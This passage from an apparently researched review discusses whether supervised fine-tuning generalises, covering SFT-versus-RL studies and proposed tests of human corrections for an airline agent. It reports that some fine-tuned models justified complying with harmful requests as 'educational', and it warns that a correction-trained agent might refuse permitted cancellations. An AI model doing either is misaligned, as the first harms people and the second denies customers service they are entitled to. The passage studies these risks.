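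Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, attribute the poor generalization of supervised fine-tuning to its loss function. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, the gradient of −log *p* is −1/*p* times the gradient of *p*, so a token at 1% gets a weight of 100 and a token at 50% gets a weight of 2. They multiply the loss for each token by *p* to cancel this weighting, which improved results in mathematics, coding and tasks with images. This method may be less suitable for corrections, because the tokens the model gives low probability are often the ones the annotator most wants it to learn.

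Other researchers argue that the comparison didn't give supervised training enough of what it needs to generalise, such as repeated passes through the data. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics solutions with long reasoning written by another model. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model had improved at mathematics but hardly at anything else. After eight passes, its score had also risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in coding and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions. Scores in unrelated subjects often fell before they rose, so a developer who stops early may conclude that the training doesn't generalise. Weaker models gained little and mostly learned to write longer answers.

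In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning usually trains a model on several attempts at each question, while supervised training uses one correct answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it on general reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised training on one answer per question did worse. When they matched the total number of attempts, about 138,000 including 98,000 wrong ones, supervised training did about as well as reinforcement learning.

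Answers from a stronger model carried over less well than answers from a copy of the student that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The best large mixture, with 90% of its answers from that copy and 10% from the stronger model, beat reinforcement learning on general reasoning. Producing the copy still required reinforcement learning, so a developer couldn't skip that step. These results are consistent with cases where agents did badly when they copied an expert whose way of working didn't suit them.

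Together, the replies refute the claim that supervised training can only memorise, as does JudgeMix's success with unseen apps after supervised training. The replies do not establish that the two methods are equally good for agents, because most used questions with a single answer. In the agent experiment by Lv and colleagues, both methods performed worse when the environment changed.

### Harm outside the corrected task

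Narrow training can also damage skills the agent already had. In an extreme case, Chu and colleagues' navigator lost nearly all its ability to follow the left-and-right rule while being trained with compass directions, probably because it kept using compass directions when the rule had changed. A developer who tested only with compass directions would have missed the loss.

Training on poor labels can make a model much worse at tasks outside the labels' subject. When Ren and colleagues trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on lower-quality mathematics solutions, its coding score fell from 37.5% to 20.4% and its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 52.8%. Training on good solutions with long reasoning improved models' reasoning but made them less safe. The trained models sometimes justified complying with harmful requests, for example by deciding that the purpose was educational.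 Safety declined much less when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same solutions.

This complicates the case for adding reasons to annotations. Reasons about ethics made Claude behave better, but long reasoning about mathematics made other models easier to misuse. The effect probably depends on what the reasoning is about and on the rest of the training.

None of these experiments used human corrections of an agent's mistakes. At the airline, an agent trained on corrections of hundreds of wrongful cancellations may start refusing cancellations that the rules allow. Supervisors could guard against this by including permitted cancellations in the training data, and by testing the agent on tasks such as seat changes and baggage questions before and after each round of training. They should not judge the result too early, because Ren and colleagues' models often got worse at other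 subjects before they improved. Rules such as OopsieRecover's and corrections kept in a prompt avoid this problem because they leave the model unchanged, but they can still cause mistakes in situations where they don't apply.

### The missing tests of human annotations

Human corrections have helped robots in new positions, in new scenes and on a second, similar task. There is no comparable evidence for language-model agents. ByteDance and Xiaomi used human corrections to train computer-use agents but reported results only for complete systems, so the effect of the corrections can't be isolated. In the tests with unseen tools, larger mazes and ethical dilemmas, models or programs supplied the labels instead of people.

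The airline could fill the gap in evidence on tool use with the comparisons described earlier, of supervisors' corrections with their demonstrations and with a model's labels. It would keep all conversations about baggage and loyalty points out of the training data, then test each agent on new cancellations, new kinds of booking requests, and finally baggage and loyalty points. If human corrections beat the model's only on cancellations, the supervisors have mostly taught the agent facts about fares, but if they also do better on baggage, the supervisors have taught it something about how to do the job.

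A second test would check whether brief human explanations help. The best evidence that reasons help comes from text that models wrote, often with detailed instructions and a round of rewriting, but a supervisor at the end of a shift may write only "should have checked the fare". The airline could train three agents on the same corrected actions, one with no reasons, one with the supervisor's own words, and one with a model's expanded version of them, and compare the agents on the tools it had held out. The agent trained on the expanded version might do best if the model turned a remark about fares into a general rule, or worst if the model added a rule the supervisor never meant.
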